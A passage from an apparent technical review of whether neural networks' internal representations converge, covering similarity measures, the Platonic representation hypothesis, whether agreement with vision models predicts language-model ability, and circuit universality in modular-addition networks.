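|---|---|
| CKNNA | Whether two models agree about each input's nearest neighbours |
| Distance correlation | Whether the distances between all inputs rise and fall together in two models |
| Intrinsic dimension | How many variables are needed to describe one model's activations |
| Information imbalance | Whether an input's nearest neighbour in one model is also close in the other |

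To calculate the information imbalance from model A to model B, the researcher finds each input's nearest neighbour in A and looks up that neighbour's rank among the input's neighbours in B. The imbalance is twice the average rank divided by the number of inputs. It is near 0 if A's neighbours predict B's, and near 1 if they are unrelated. The imbalance from B to A can be different, so researchers can use the two values to tell whether one model contains information the other lacks.

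Edamadaka and colleagues compared similarity with the error in predicted energy. The models had learned from quantum-mechanical calculations with different conventions, so the researchers first subtracted the part of the energy that follows from the number of atoms of each element. They then tested the models on 1,000 structures from OMat24, a materials dataset that many of them had trained on. Models with lower error had higher CKNNA with the most accurate model, UMA Medium. The trend also held within model families.

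Edamadaka and colleagues found a similar trend on QM9, a dataset of small molecules, where they used distance correlation to measure similarity to a version of the model Orb V3. One exception was MACE-OFF, which had low error but little similarity to Orb V3 or the other accurate models. They interpret this as a sign that MACE-OFF has learned a solution that works for QM9 but generalises less well, and point out that Orb V3 does much better than MACE-OFF on GMTKN55, a broader test of molecular chemistry.

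They may be right, but the evidence that MACE-OFF is the narrower model comes from another benchmark. A model with a different but equally good solution could just as well have had the same similarity score. Training data may also explain the difference, because MACE-OFF learned from small molecules and most of the other potentials learned from materials. MACE-OFF differs greatly even from MACE-MP, which has a very similar architecture but learned from materials.

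Edamadaka and colleagues propose representational similarity as a benchmark of generality. By their criterion, a model approaches "foundational" status only if it performs well and its representations resemble those of other models that perform well.

### Weak models can also look alike

On materials like those in their training data, the weak models in this survey differed from one another, as in the vision survey. On OMol25, a dataset of larger molecules unlike anything most of them had trained on, nearly all the models performed poorly, yet their representations contained nearly the same information. Information imbalance and distance correlation both showed that the models were more alike on OMol25, where they performed worse, but CKNNA, which depends on close neighbours, was higher on the familiar materials.

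On familiar materials, models with the same training data resembled each other most, even if their architectures differed, but on the unfamiliar molecules, models clustered by architecture. Models can thus be highly similar on new inputs because none of them has learned to represent the data, and their shared architecture shapes their representations instead.

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, found something similar in language models. They gave 800 problems from four benchmarks to 14 models, whose accuracy ranged from 24.5 to 70.9 percent. The average CKA between models was 0.897 on problems that at most four models solved and 0.830 on problems that at least ten solved. An overlap score based on nearest neighbours was also higher on the harder problems. They suggest that attention spreads more evenly over the text of hard problems, which would make the activations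 less specific to each model, but their evidence is correlational.

The pattern varied by subject.

| Subject | CKA on hard problems minus CKA on easy ones |
|---|---|
| Science | 0.110 |
| Common misconceptions | 0.084 |
| Common sense | 0.007 |
| Mathematics | −0.122 |

The four differences average 0.02, compared with 0.067 for all the problems, so part of the overall gap may come from a different mix of subjects in the hard and easy problems. Oddly, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 model had an accuracy of 51 percent, below the 55 percent of the 1.5-billion-parameter version, which suggests that the test conditions lowered some models' scores.

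The CKA values are hard to interpret too, because Usama and Chang did not calibrate them. The formula given earlier yields a CKA of about 0.95 for pure noise with about 200 problems and a layer of 4,096 neurons, although the chance level for real activations is lower.

Their comparison with untrained models is more informative. Networks with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864 with one another, compared with only 0.612 for trained networks. Neighbour overlap was also higher without training, at 0.59 compared with 0.44. Both overlaps are far above chance, which would be below 0.01 for five neighbours among 800 problems. Presumably, problems with similar wording or format get similar activations in any transformer. Untrained models can't solve the problems, so similarity within a group of language models doesn't indicate ability. A ranking by similarity to a strong model might still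 put untrained networks near the bottom, since the untrained networks were compared only with one another.

Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared 16 language models using representational similarity analysis (RSA) to examine which properties of a text make models' representations more alike. On web text, the average score was about 0.53 over all pairs of inputs but about 0.10 over the closest pairs. Some of that drop is expected, because a correlation usually falls when it covers a narrower range of distances.

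In another test, one model received sentences such as "The president advised the doctor" while the other received them with the roles reversed. The similarity hardly changed, so agreement on these sentences came mostly from the shared words. Reversing the logic of a sentence, for example by changing "nobody" to "a person", lowered the similarity from 0.43 to 0.18. Even lists of invented words gave a similarity of 0.31. Two models could therefore look similar on ordinary sentences even if only one keeps track of who advised whom, which a benchmark question might require.

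### Shared data, architecture and training

Several surveys have tried to separate the causes of similarity between models. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports a regression of similarity, across 435 pairs of models, on properties such as size, depth, width, training objective and amount of data. Pairs were more similar if both models had been trained on a lot of data, and if both had learned from text with a text objective. The paper's explanation is that more data makes representations less noisy. If so, similarity could rise with ability because both depend on the amount of data.

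*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compares more closely matched models, including 25 networks with the same architecture and images but different tasks, and seven versions of the image-text model CLIP that differ only in their training data. No single design choice explained how much a model's representation was shared with others, and the choice of training data usually made little difference. But very narrow data did matter. A network trained only on faces had a universality score of 0.056, while otherwise identical networks trained on varied objects scored 0.102 to 0.106.

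This seems to conflict with the materials survey, where training data mattered most. One possible reason is that large photograph collections have much the same content, while datasets of crystals and of small molecules have little in common.

Yu and colleagues checked their results on 51 models from four architecture families, and models resembled others in their own family much more than models in other families. The reference model was a ConvNeXt, which gives other ConvNeXts an advantage unrelated to accuracy. But among the ResNets, those closer to the reference tended to be more accurate. This is the best evidence in these surveys that similarity to a strong model is somewhat informative about ability even within a family, though larger or better-trained ResNets might be both closer to the reference and more accurate.

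*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports that two vision models can be relatively similar on one set of images and not on another. The link between similarity and behaviour on tasks also varied across sets of images, and was strongest for sets from a single domain. A ranking of models made with photographs of places might not hold for medical scans.

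### Choosing the reference

In every survey that used a reference model, the researchers chose it by performance. Edamadaka and colleagues used energy error, and Yu and colleagues used ImageNet accuracy. To avoid relying on a benchmark, a researcher could instead choose the model with the highest average similarity to all the others. But if many of the models share an architecture or a training set, this might only find the most typical model in the largest such group.

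*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* shows how ranking models by similarity can go wrong. It compares world models, which are networks that predict how a simulated environment will change. The models have the same kind of predictor but receive images through different encoders. The reference was the model with the DINOv2-S encoder, which had the best overall planning results. The models with the three larger DINOv2 encoders (B, L and G) had the highest mKNN with the reference, and the model with a ResNet encoder had the lowest. The table gives results for two of the five environments, which involve steering through a maze and moving loose particles into place.

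| Encoder | Maze: success rate | Particles: error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-S (reference) | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| DINOv2-B | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| DINOv2-L | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| DINOv2-G | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| SigLIP | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| MAE | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| ResNet | 0.76 | 0.85 |

Ranking the models by similarity to the reference would put the three siblings right after it. In the maze, every other model outperformed the siblings, including the ResNet one. With the particles, the models with SigLIP and MAE encoders beat both the siblings and the reference. In the other four environments, the ResNet model was both the least similar and the worst. It also remained the least similar when the researchers used SigLIP or MAE as the reference, so changing the reference would not have corrected its rank for the maze.

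A score of this kind also can't rank any model above the reference, because the reference is perfectly similar to itself. If a new model is better, someone has to find that out by testing it and then make it the reference. The old and new scores are then no longer comparable.

### Measures that need no reference model

Brain recordings can serve as a reference that doesn't have to be chosen with a benchmark. Yu and colleagues used each model's activations for a set of photographs to predict brain scans of people looking at the same photographs. Models that better predicted activity in the extrastriate body area, a higher visual region, tended to have higher ImageNet accuracy. How well models predicted activity in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, was not significantly related to their accuracy. The relationship in the body area was weaker among ResNets, which all explained between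 19.9 and 22.5 percent of the variance there. Scoring models this way would still favour those that process images as people do.

Their other measure, local intrinsic dimension, needs only one model and no labels. It estimates in how many independent directions the activations vary around a typical input. On a line, doubling the distance from a point doubles the number of neighbours within reach, while on a flat surface it quadruples it. Yu and colleagues estimate the dimension *m* at an input from the distances *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₖ to its *K* nearest neighbours:

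1/*m* = [1/(*K* − 1)] · Σⱼ log(*T*ₖ / *T*ⱼ),

where *j* runs from 1 to *K* − 1 and *T*ₖ is the distance to the farthest of the *K* neighbours. They then average *m* over the inputs. A lower dimension went with higher ImageNet accuracy, greater similarity to the reference model and better prediction of brain activity. Larger models and models with more training data had lower dimensions.

Unlike a symmetric similarity score, dimension ranks models, but a low dimension can't be enough to make a model capable. A network that placed all its inputs along a line according to their brightness would have a dimension of about 1 and be nearly useless. The correlations also depended on *K*. They were strongest for small neighbourhoods and in some analyses changed sign for large ones. To compare architectures, Yu and colleagues used the values of *K* that had worked best on ConvNeXt, which were 50 for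 accuracy and 1,000 for brain activity.

In the materials survey, intrinsic dimension depended mainly on the dataset, at about 5 for QM9 and 10 for OMat24, and varied little between models. This gives little reason to expect the measure to work everywhere. The remaining differences between models depended on how the architecture handles rotated structures. Models whose representations don't change when a structure is rotated had lower dimensions than models that encode rotation to predict the direction of forces.

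## Surveys across images and text: whether convergence tracks capability

Two language models may have similar representations only because they learned from the same web pages. A language model and a vision model share much less training data, since one usually learns only from text and the other only from images. If better language models still resemble vision models more closely, overlap in training text can't be the reason. A vision model could then serve as a yardstick for language models, and researchers could choose it without using a language benchmark.

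### Better language models agree more with vision models

Huh and colleagues reported such a trend in 2024. They took 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions, gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models, and calculated the mutual nearest-neighbour score, mKNN, with ten neighbours. They measured the quality of each language model on about four million tokens of web text, using bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to encode one byte of text. A model that predicts the text better needs fewer bits.

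The better a language model predicted text, the more similar its representations were to those of the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Better vision models also had representations more similar to those of language models. The most similar were versions of CLIP, which learns from images together with their captions. Their similarity to language models fell after further training on image classification, so a vision model's representations can become less like those of language models as it specialises.

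Huh and colleagues then compared language models' agreement with DINOv2, a family of vision models, to their scores on two benchmarks. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of an everyday situation, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. Models that agreed more with DINOv2 scored higher on both. The relationship was roughly linear for HellaSwag but looked more like the sudden emergence of an ability for GSM8K, where the same difference in agreement could go with a small or a large difference in mathematical skill.

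Agreement with a model trained on images can be used to rank language models by their mathematics scores, but the highest agreement was only 0.16 out of a possible 1. At that level, an image and its caption shared an average of 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours, compared with about 0.1 for unrelated models. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a sign of major differences. Part of the gap arises because captions leave out information in the image. When Huh and colleagues had a language model shorten very detailed captions to various lengths, agreement was higher for the longer versions.

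### What remains after calibration

Many of the better language models were also wider and deeper, which can raise similarity scores by itself. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić therefore recalculated the trend using their method of comparing each score with scores from shuffled pairs. They compared 12 language models from three families with 17 vision models, for a total of 204 model pairs. For each similarity measure, they correlated the scores with the language models' ranking by text prediction.

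| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN, 10 neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, 100 neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| CKNNA, 10 neighbours | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The row for Procrustes distance covers only the 48 pairs that include a DINOv2 model, because calibrating this measure takes a lot of computation. Debiased CKA already corrects for width, but not for choosing the best of many layer pairs, which may be why it still had a correlation of 0.65 before calibration.

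After calibration, all 204 pairs were still more alike than chance would predict, by both CKA and mKNN. However, the tendency of CKA to rise with the quality of the language model mostly disappeared. A correlation of 0.45 isn't negligible, but Gröger, Wen and Brbić found no systematic increase in the calibrated scores.

The 204 pairs also contain less information than their number suggests, because they include only 12 language models. Within each family, the better models are generally larger, so even the correlation of 0.84 for mKNN doesn't show that agreement tracks ability any better than the number of parameters does.

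Gröger, Wen and Brbić propose a weaker hypothesis, which they call Aristotelian after Plato's student. It holds that networks are converging on shared neighbourhoods, so they increasingly agree about which inputs are close to each other. Suppose a vision model and a language model both place a lighthouse nearest to a pier and next nearest to a sailing boat, but the boat is twice as far away as the pier in the vision model and only slightly farther in the language model. The two models agree on the neighbours but not on the distances. The researchers found this pattern using a version of CKA that counts only very close inputs, which showed no similarity after calibration.

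The hypothesis is weaker because shared distances guarantee shared neighbours but not the reverse, so evidence for it doesn't establish the Platonic one.

The pattern was similar for video. Calibrated CKA between video and language models showed no trend, and mKNN rose with the quality of the language model only for the two larger video models. The smaller video models seemed to limit agreement with every language model.

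### Agreement among millions of candidates

An input's nearest neighbours depend on which other inputs are available. Among 1,024 assorted Wikipedia images, a car's nearest neighbour may be the only other vehicle, so two models can agree on it for lack of alternatives. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) examines how adding alternatives affects this agreement. Its authors include Alexei Efros, the Berkeley critic of the Platonic hypothesis.

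They kept the original 1,024 images and captions as queries but searched for their neighbours in larger collections of up to 1 million pairs from Wikipedia and 15 million from the wider web. Before searching, they removed duplicate captions and nearly identical images. The table gives the scores for a DINOv2 model and OpenLLaMA-3B, a language model with three billion parameters.

| Candidates | mKNN, 10 neighbours | mKNN, 1 neighbour |
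|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

With more candidates, each model found closer neighbours, but the two models usually found different ones. For a picture of a car, the vision model might find a car in the same pose and the language model a caption about the same make of car. Both matches are sensible, but they count as a disagreement.

To check whether mKNN scores always fall sharply in large collections, Koepke and colleagues compared text models with each other and image models with each other, using one neighbour and up to a million candidates. Two sizes of OpenLLaMA scored between 0.59 and 0.62 at every collection size, and two sizes of DINOv2 scored between 0.35 and 0.45. Each pair comes from a single model family, which raises its scores, but DINOv2 and CLIP, which are trained differently, also remained fairly stable. Scores within images or within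 text fell by at most half, while the score between images and text fell about fiftyfold.

This comparison isn't quite fair, because two language models read the same caption, whereas an image and its caption contain different information. Koepke and colleagues therefore had Google's Gemini write a description of about 500 words for each of a million images. The longer descriptions raised agreement, but it still fell as they added candidates. The same decline occurred when they chose the best pair of layers again for each collection, and when they used other vision and language models.

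When Koepke and colleagues always counted 1 percent of the candidates as neighbours, which means about ten among 1,024 and 10,000 among a million, agreement stayed about the same as the collection grew. Among a million candidates, better language models agreed more with DINOv2 when the researchers counted 10,000 neighbours, but not when they counted ten.

Koepke and colleagues conclude that the neighbourhoods in the earlier studies were too broad to be local. In a set of 1,024 assorted images, an input's ten nearest neighbours show little more than its broad category. On this view, the "local" similarity that survived calibration is agreement about those broad categories.

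Whether 0.008 is low depends on the comparison. Unrelated models would score about 0.0000007 with ten neighbours among 15 million candidates, so 0.008 is roughly 12,000 times chance. Models that agreed only on broad categories would also score lower. If each category covered 1 percent of the collection, or 150,000 items, and the ten neighbours were random members of the right category, the score would be about 0.00007. The actual score of 0.008 suggests some finer agreement, but most of the surviving matches that Koepke and colleagues illustrate were near-duplicates their filter missed, such as the same picture cropped slightly differently. They also argue that a high multiple of chance isn't the right standard, because two identical representations would agree at every level of detail.

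Another of their experiments suggests that part of the fall may come from the measure itself. They used a dataset with 12 generated images for each caption. As they added the images one at a time, mKNN with ten neighbours dropped from 0.119 to 0.012, because images made from the same caption became each other's nearest neighbours, while the caption's neighbours were still captions of other images. CKA stayed between 0.63 and 0.66. Koepke and colleagues attribute the drop to mKNN and not to the models. A collection of 15 million web images presumably contains many groups of images that fit the same caption, so it may cause a milder version of this problem.

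### How high the score could be

A score of 0.16 is hard to judge against the maximum of 1, because even two good vision models score below 1 with each other. The score between two good models that take the same kind of input is a more realistic ceiling. Koepke and colleagues estimated this ceiling on images from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes, with detailed captions by Gemini. They used representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares how two models rank the distances between all pairs of inputs. Vision models from the same family scored about 0.95 with each other, and DINOv2 scored about 0.82 with its successor DINOv3. The table compares the scores between vision and language models with this ceiling.

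| Measure | Image-text similarity as a share of the ceiling |
|---|---|
| CKA | 83 to 92 percent |
| RSA within each class | 77 to 85 percent |
| RSA over all images | 51 to 58 percent |

CKA is close to the ceiling because a few large components dominate it, as in the deletion experiments with BERT. Koepke and colleagues tested this by keeping only the largest components of each model's activations. The RSA score between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA was 0.75 with the three largest components but only 0.55 with all of them, while CKA hardly changed. For pairs of vision models and pairs of language models, the score barely fell when the smaller components were included, so those components aren't noise. They are similar across vision models and across language models, but not between the two kinds of model.

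Adding detail to captions reduced the gap only until they reached about 100 to 250 words. Beyond that length, agreement between image and text representations stopped rising, although the representations of different language models still matched closely. Missing information in the captions therefore can't explain the whole gap.

Koepke and colleagues interpret these results as agreement on coarse structure and disagreement on fine structure. The middle row of the table doesn't fit this interpretation well. The order of distances within a class, such as among pictures of one dog breed, is a fine distinction, yet vision and language models come closer to the ceiling there than over all images. When the researchers reduced each class to its average, the RSA score between images and text was 0.79, compared with 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. The models' representations therefore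 match fairly well in how the classes are arranged and within each class taken separately, and match least over all the individual images together.

### Shared links and shared distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) raises a different objection to the shared-neighbourhood hypothesis. The measures that kept their trend after calibration, such as mKNN, are local and mainly compare which inputs are neighbours. Those that lost it, such as CKA, are global and depend on the sizes of distances or similarities. The first group could therefore have kept its trend either because its measures are local or because they mainly compare which inputs are neighbours.

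To separate them, the researchers needed a global measure that ignores distances, so they compared the models' minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. For 1,024 inputs, each tree has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. On the same Wikipedia data, the same 204 pairs of models all scored above chance after calibration, and larger models generally scored higher. The rank correlation between this score and mKNN was 0.968. You et al. conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods to a structure that spans all the inputs.

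The minimum spanning tree reflects global structure less than this suggests. If no two distances are equal, the tree contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. Each link can connect at most two inputs to their nearest neighbours, so at least 512 of the 1,023 links join an input to its nearest neighbour. A high correlation with mKNN is therefore unsurprising, and it doesn't show that the models' trees have similar links between distant groups of inputs.

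You and colleagues then added distances to both measures. Instead of counting each shared link as 1, they gave it the weight

*w* = exp(−|log *D*₁ − log *D*₂| / τ),

where *D*₁ and *D*₂ are the lengths of the link in the two models, after rescaling each model's distances to a common size. The number τ sets how strict the comparison is. A smaller τ penalises the same difference in length more heavily.

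| τ | Weight of a link whose lengths differ by 10 percent | Share of the mKNN score that remains | Share of the tree score that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6 percent | 83.0 percent |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2 percent | 34.9 percent |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8 percent | 5.5 percent |

The scores had to fall, since every weight is at most 1. The first two rows are roughly what we would expect if the lengths of shared links typically differed by 10 to 20 percent. Differences that small would not be strong evidence of agreement, because distances between neighbours in high-dimensional spaces tend to be similar anyway.

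As the comparison became stricter, both measures showed larger models gaining less over smaller ones from the same family. You and colleagues tested this with rank correlations, which don't change when all scores shrink in proportion. So the models became more alike in which inputs they link, but much less clearly in how far apart they place them. The results were similar for 143 pairs of video and language models.

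### Shared attributes as an explanation

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* offers a possible reason why models would agree on neighbours but not on distances. It assumes that every input has a short list of attributes, such as "dog", "beach" and "running", and that each model represents the input as a weighted sum of directions, one for each attribute:

*f*(*x*) = *A*(*z* ∘ *m*) + noise.

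Here *z* is a list of ones and zeros that records which attributes the input has, and it is the same for every model. Each model has its own directions in *A* and its own weights *m*, which multiply the entries of *z* one by one. A vision model might give "beach" a large weight because sand fills much of the picture, while a language model might give more weight to "dog".

If the directions are nearly perpendicular and the noise is small, the dot product of two inputs depends mainly on the attributes they share. The paper proves that two inputs that share enough attributes then have a high dot product in every such model, and that two inputs with a high dot product must share at least a certain number of attributes. Nearly the same inputs are therefore close together in each model, although the exact dot products vary with the weights. The two thresholds in the proof differ, so the order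 of the closest inputs can still vary between models. This would fit the results of Koepke and colleagues, in which the nearest 1 percent of candidates matched across models but the ten nearest seldom did.

The paper attributes the greater agreement among more capable models to the noise term, which shrinks as models learn from more data. To test this on common English words, the researchers compared language models with text-embedding models, which turn a text into a single list of numbers. Agreement fell for rarer words in line with one over the square root of a word's frequency, the rate at which sampling error grows. If noise explains the trend, agreement should level off once the noise is small compared with the differences in weights and directions, even if models keep improving in other ways.

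*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* also questions Gröger, Wen and Brbić's explanation of why CKA rises with width. They derive the effect from tables of independent noise, but real activations have a lot of structure. The paper suggests instead that wider layers can fit more directions that are nearly perpendicular, so attributes interfere less with each other and models become more alike. This challenges the derivation more than the correction, because calibration shuffles the models' own activations and so doesn't assume independent noise.

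None of these four 2026 papers disputes that vision and language models agree more than chance, or that better language models agreed more with vision models in the original data. They disagree about whether the models share local neighbourhoods, a web of links across all the inputs, or broad categories. However, only Koepke and colleagues varied the number of candidates, and with 1,024 inputs both the ten nearest neighbours and the spanning tree could reflect broad categories. Repeating the tree comparison with a million inputs would help settle this.

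### Whether the trend predicts newer models

Whether agreement can replace a benchmark depends less on what the models share than on whether agreement keeps rising with ability in models that weren't used to find the trend. Koepke and colleagues tested this by fitting a line to 19 language models from the original study, to predict a model's agreement with DINOv2 from its benchmark score. They then applied the line to 36 newer models, including versions of Qwen3, Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS.

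They judged the predictions by *R*², which compares the line's errors with those of a much simpler guess, the average agreement of the newer models:

*R*² = 1 − Σ(*a* − *â*)² / Σ(*a* − *ā*)².

Here *a* is a model's actual agreement, *â* is the line's prediction and *ā* is the average agreement. *R*² is 1 if the predictions are perfect, 0 if they are as accurate as guessing the average for every model, and negative if they are less accurate than that. For example, suppose three new models have agreement scores of 0.13, 0.15 and 0.17, and the line predicts 0.15, 0.17 and 0.19. Each prediction is off by 0.02, so the squared errors add up to 0.0012. Guessing the average, 0.15, for all three gives squared errors that add up to 0.0008, so *R*² is 1 − 0.0012/0.0008 = −0.5.

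The table shows the results, averaged over four sizes of DINOv2.

| Benchmark | What it tests | *R*², 19 older models | *R*², 36 newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext | Predicting text | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| HellaSwag | Common sense | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| ARC | Science questions | 0.70 | −0.58 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 0.43 | −0.66 |
| LogiQA2 | Logical reasoning | 0.43 | −1.41 |
| GSM8K | Mathematics | 0.34 | −1.75 |

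The old line still had some predictive value for Wikitext and HellaSwag, but for the four knowledge and reasoning benchmarks it was worse than guessing the average. Even among the models used to fit it, the line had explained less than half of the variation, except on ARC.

*R*² can be negative even if agreement still rises with ability. In the example with three models, the line puts them in the right order and is wrong only by a constant amount. But Koepke and colleagues also found that newer models that outperformed Llama-3-70B, the best of the older models, did not agree more with DINOv2. Agreement seemed to level off or even fall.

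They checked whether later training stages could be responsible, since many newer models are also trained to follow instructions or to reason step by step. They applied the line separately to 25 newer models with only the initial training on text and to 20 with further training. The old line failed for both groups on all six benchmarks. For the models with only initial training, *R*² was −0.23 on HellaSwag and −0.27 on Wikitext. The partial success on these two benchmarks therefore depends on which newer models the test includes. Some of the difference may be arithmetic, because a group of similar models varies less, which lowers *R*² for errors of the same size.

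With calibrated RSA and calibrated CKA, *R*² for the newer models was negative on all six benchmarks, so the choice of mKNN doesn't explain the failure either. The older models had shown little trend with CKA, where the line explained at most about 32 percent of the variation among them. With RSA, it had explained 60 percent on HellaSwag and 69 percent on Wikitext.

Agreement with a vision model may reflect how well a language model has learned the ordinary content of captions. Among the older models, those that predicted text better were also better at mathematics, so agreement correlated with both. Developers have since improved reasoning in ways that may hardly change how a model represents a caption about a lighthouse. Koepke and colleagues point out that Wikitext and HellaSwag, where the trend held in part, are closely tied to predicting text.

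Using agreement in place of a benchmark would mean inferring a model's ability from its agreement. This doesn't work where agreement has levelled off, because models with very different mathematics scores have nearly the same agreement. The test also covers only models with public weights, which leaves out the leading commercial models.

The plateau could still be due to the vision models. Koepke and colleagues used only DINOv2. They found the same pattern with all four sizes, but a fixed vision model may limit how much any language model can agree with it, as the smaller video models seemed to do. They leave improving both kinds of model together to future work. If agreement rose again with a better vision model, that would support the Platonic hypothesis, but researchers would need another test to know when to replace the vision model, as they would with any reference model.

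## Case studies of neurons and circuits found in more than one network

Researchers who study circuits establish what a particular neuron or circuit does in one network and then look for it in others. This can show which parts two networks have in common, which similarity scores don't. If every capable network developed the same parts, a researcher could check whether a new model has the parts an ability requires without giving it a test.

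### From matched neurons to universality

Li, Yosinski and colleagues made an early attempt to find the same neurons in different networks in *Convergent Learning* (2015). They trained four copies of a slightly modified AlexNet, an image classifier, from different random starting weights. The copies were almost equally accurate on ImageNet, at 58.65 to 58.84 percent. The researchers matched each neuron in one copy with the neuron in the same layer of another copy whose activations correlated most strongly with its own.

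Some neurons had nearly perfect counterparts, with correlations close to 1, but the worst-matched ones reached only about 0.3. Some features had therefore formed in one network but not in any single neuron of the other. When Li and colleagues required each neuron to have a different partner, many of the weaker matches became much worse. They suggest that one network might use six neurons for human faces where another uses five, which leaves one neuron with an almost unrelated partner. All four networks had practically the same score, so neither the shared nor the unshared neurons could have been used to rank them.

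In 2020, Olah and colleagues generalised such findings into the claim of universality, but did not think correlations were enough to establish it. A fur detector and a dog-body detector would respond to many of the same photographs even though they are different features. Olah and colleagues wanted researchers to work out what a feature does in each network, and then show that similar weights connect it to similar neighbours.

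"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" gives evidence, which it calls anecdotal, that two simple features occur in several networks. Curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors were both found in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. A high-low frequency detector responds to fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other, as at the edge of an object against a blurred background. A couple of such low-level features also formed in networks trained on photographs of places. Because AlexNet is far less accurate than ResNetV2-50 and both have these features, their presence alone can't distinguish the more accurate network from the less accurate one.

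*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes two forms of universality. Strong universality means that all networks trained in similar ways develop the same features and circuits. Weak universality means that their solutions share common principles, but the features and circuits that implement those principles vary somewhat arbitrarily from network to network. Under strong universality, a missing circuit would suggest that a model lacks the corresponding ability. Under weak universality, the model may have learned a different circuit for the same ability, so a researcher has to know all the possible circuits before drawing any conclusion.

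### Adding numbers on a circle

Large networks are too complicated for researchers to recover everything they compute, so the most thorough studies use small networks trained on precisely defined tasks. A popular one is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so that 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour clock. Neel Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that a small transformer had learned to do this by rotation. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this three-step method the Clock algorithm.

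1. The network places each number *a* on a circle, at the point (cos *wa*, sin *wa*). Here *w* = 2π*k*/*p*, where *p* is the number of hours and *k* is a whole number that sets the spacing. On an ordinary clock *k* is 1, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90.
2. It adds the two angles, using rules such as cos(*wa* + *wb*) = cos *wa* · cos *wb* − sin *wa* · sin *wb*. In the example this gives 390 degrees, which is the same direction as 30.
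3. It scores every possible answer *c* by cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* is the correct sum. The hour at 30 degrees is 1.

The second step multiplies the coordinates of one number by those of the other. A transformer can do this with attention, the mechanism that lets one token draw on information from other tokens. Zhong and colleagues trained two kinds of network to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with attention fixed at a constant value. The network with ordinary attention used the Clock algorithm, but the network with constant attention used a different one, which they named the Pizza algorithm.

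The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers instead of adding their angles. On the 12-hour clock, the pairs 0 and 1, 11 and 2, and 10 and 3 all add up to 1, and their midpoints all lie on one line through the centre. Pairs with a different sum lie on a different line, so the network only has to determine which line the midpoint is closest to, or in other words which slice of the pizza contains it. This takes absolute values rather than products, and a pair of ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value. The score for an answer *c* is

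|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is 0.97 for 0 and 1, but only 0.26 for 10 and 3. For numbers directly opposite each other it is 0, so their midpoint doesn't determine their sum. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, but the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. Networks that use the Pizza algorithm solve this by using several circles with different spacing, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

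Zhong and colleagues confirmed the difference by removing circles. The Pizza network got 32.8 percent of the sums right with one circle and 91.4 percent with three, while the Clock network got every sum right with three. When they isolated a circle in the Pizza network, the Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance in its outputs, and the Clock formula explained about 75 percent.

With all their circles in place, both networks answer every question correctly, so a benchmark that counts correct answers can't distinguish them. Knowing a network's mechanism can show where it is weakest, which the score can't. The Pizza network separates right from wrong answers least clearly when the two numbers are nearly opposite, so damage should cause errors there first.

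The algorithm a network learned depended on details of its design. When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention from none to the normal amount, weak attention led to the Pizza algorithm and strong attention to the Clock. Wider networks needed stronger attention before they switched to the Clock. Some networks seemed to combine the two algorithms. Many used neither, since only about a third of the one-layer transformers, and 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in circles. Finding the Clock circuit is therefore good evidence that a network can add, but failing to find it is very weak evidence that the network can't.

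### Whether the two algorithms are really one

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are two implementations of the same algorithm. The paper compares them to two programs that implement the same search procedure with different data structures and so compile to very different machine code.

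Their common algorithm resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. If an answer between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, it must be 3, 10, 17 or another number in that series. If it also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is in both series. Mathematicians call each series a coset. A neuron in these networks responds to what McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. Its input rises and falls like a wave around one of the circles, and it is active only for answers on one stretch of that circle. Many answers lie on any one stretch, but only the correct one lies on the active stretch of every circle. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in Clock networks, Pizza networks and plain networks without attention, with up to four layers.

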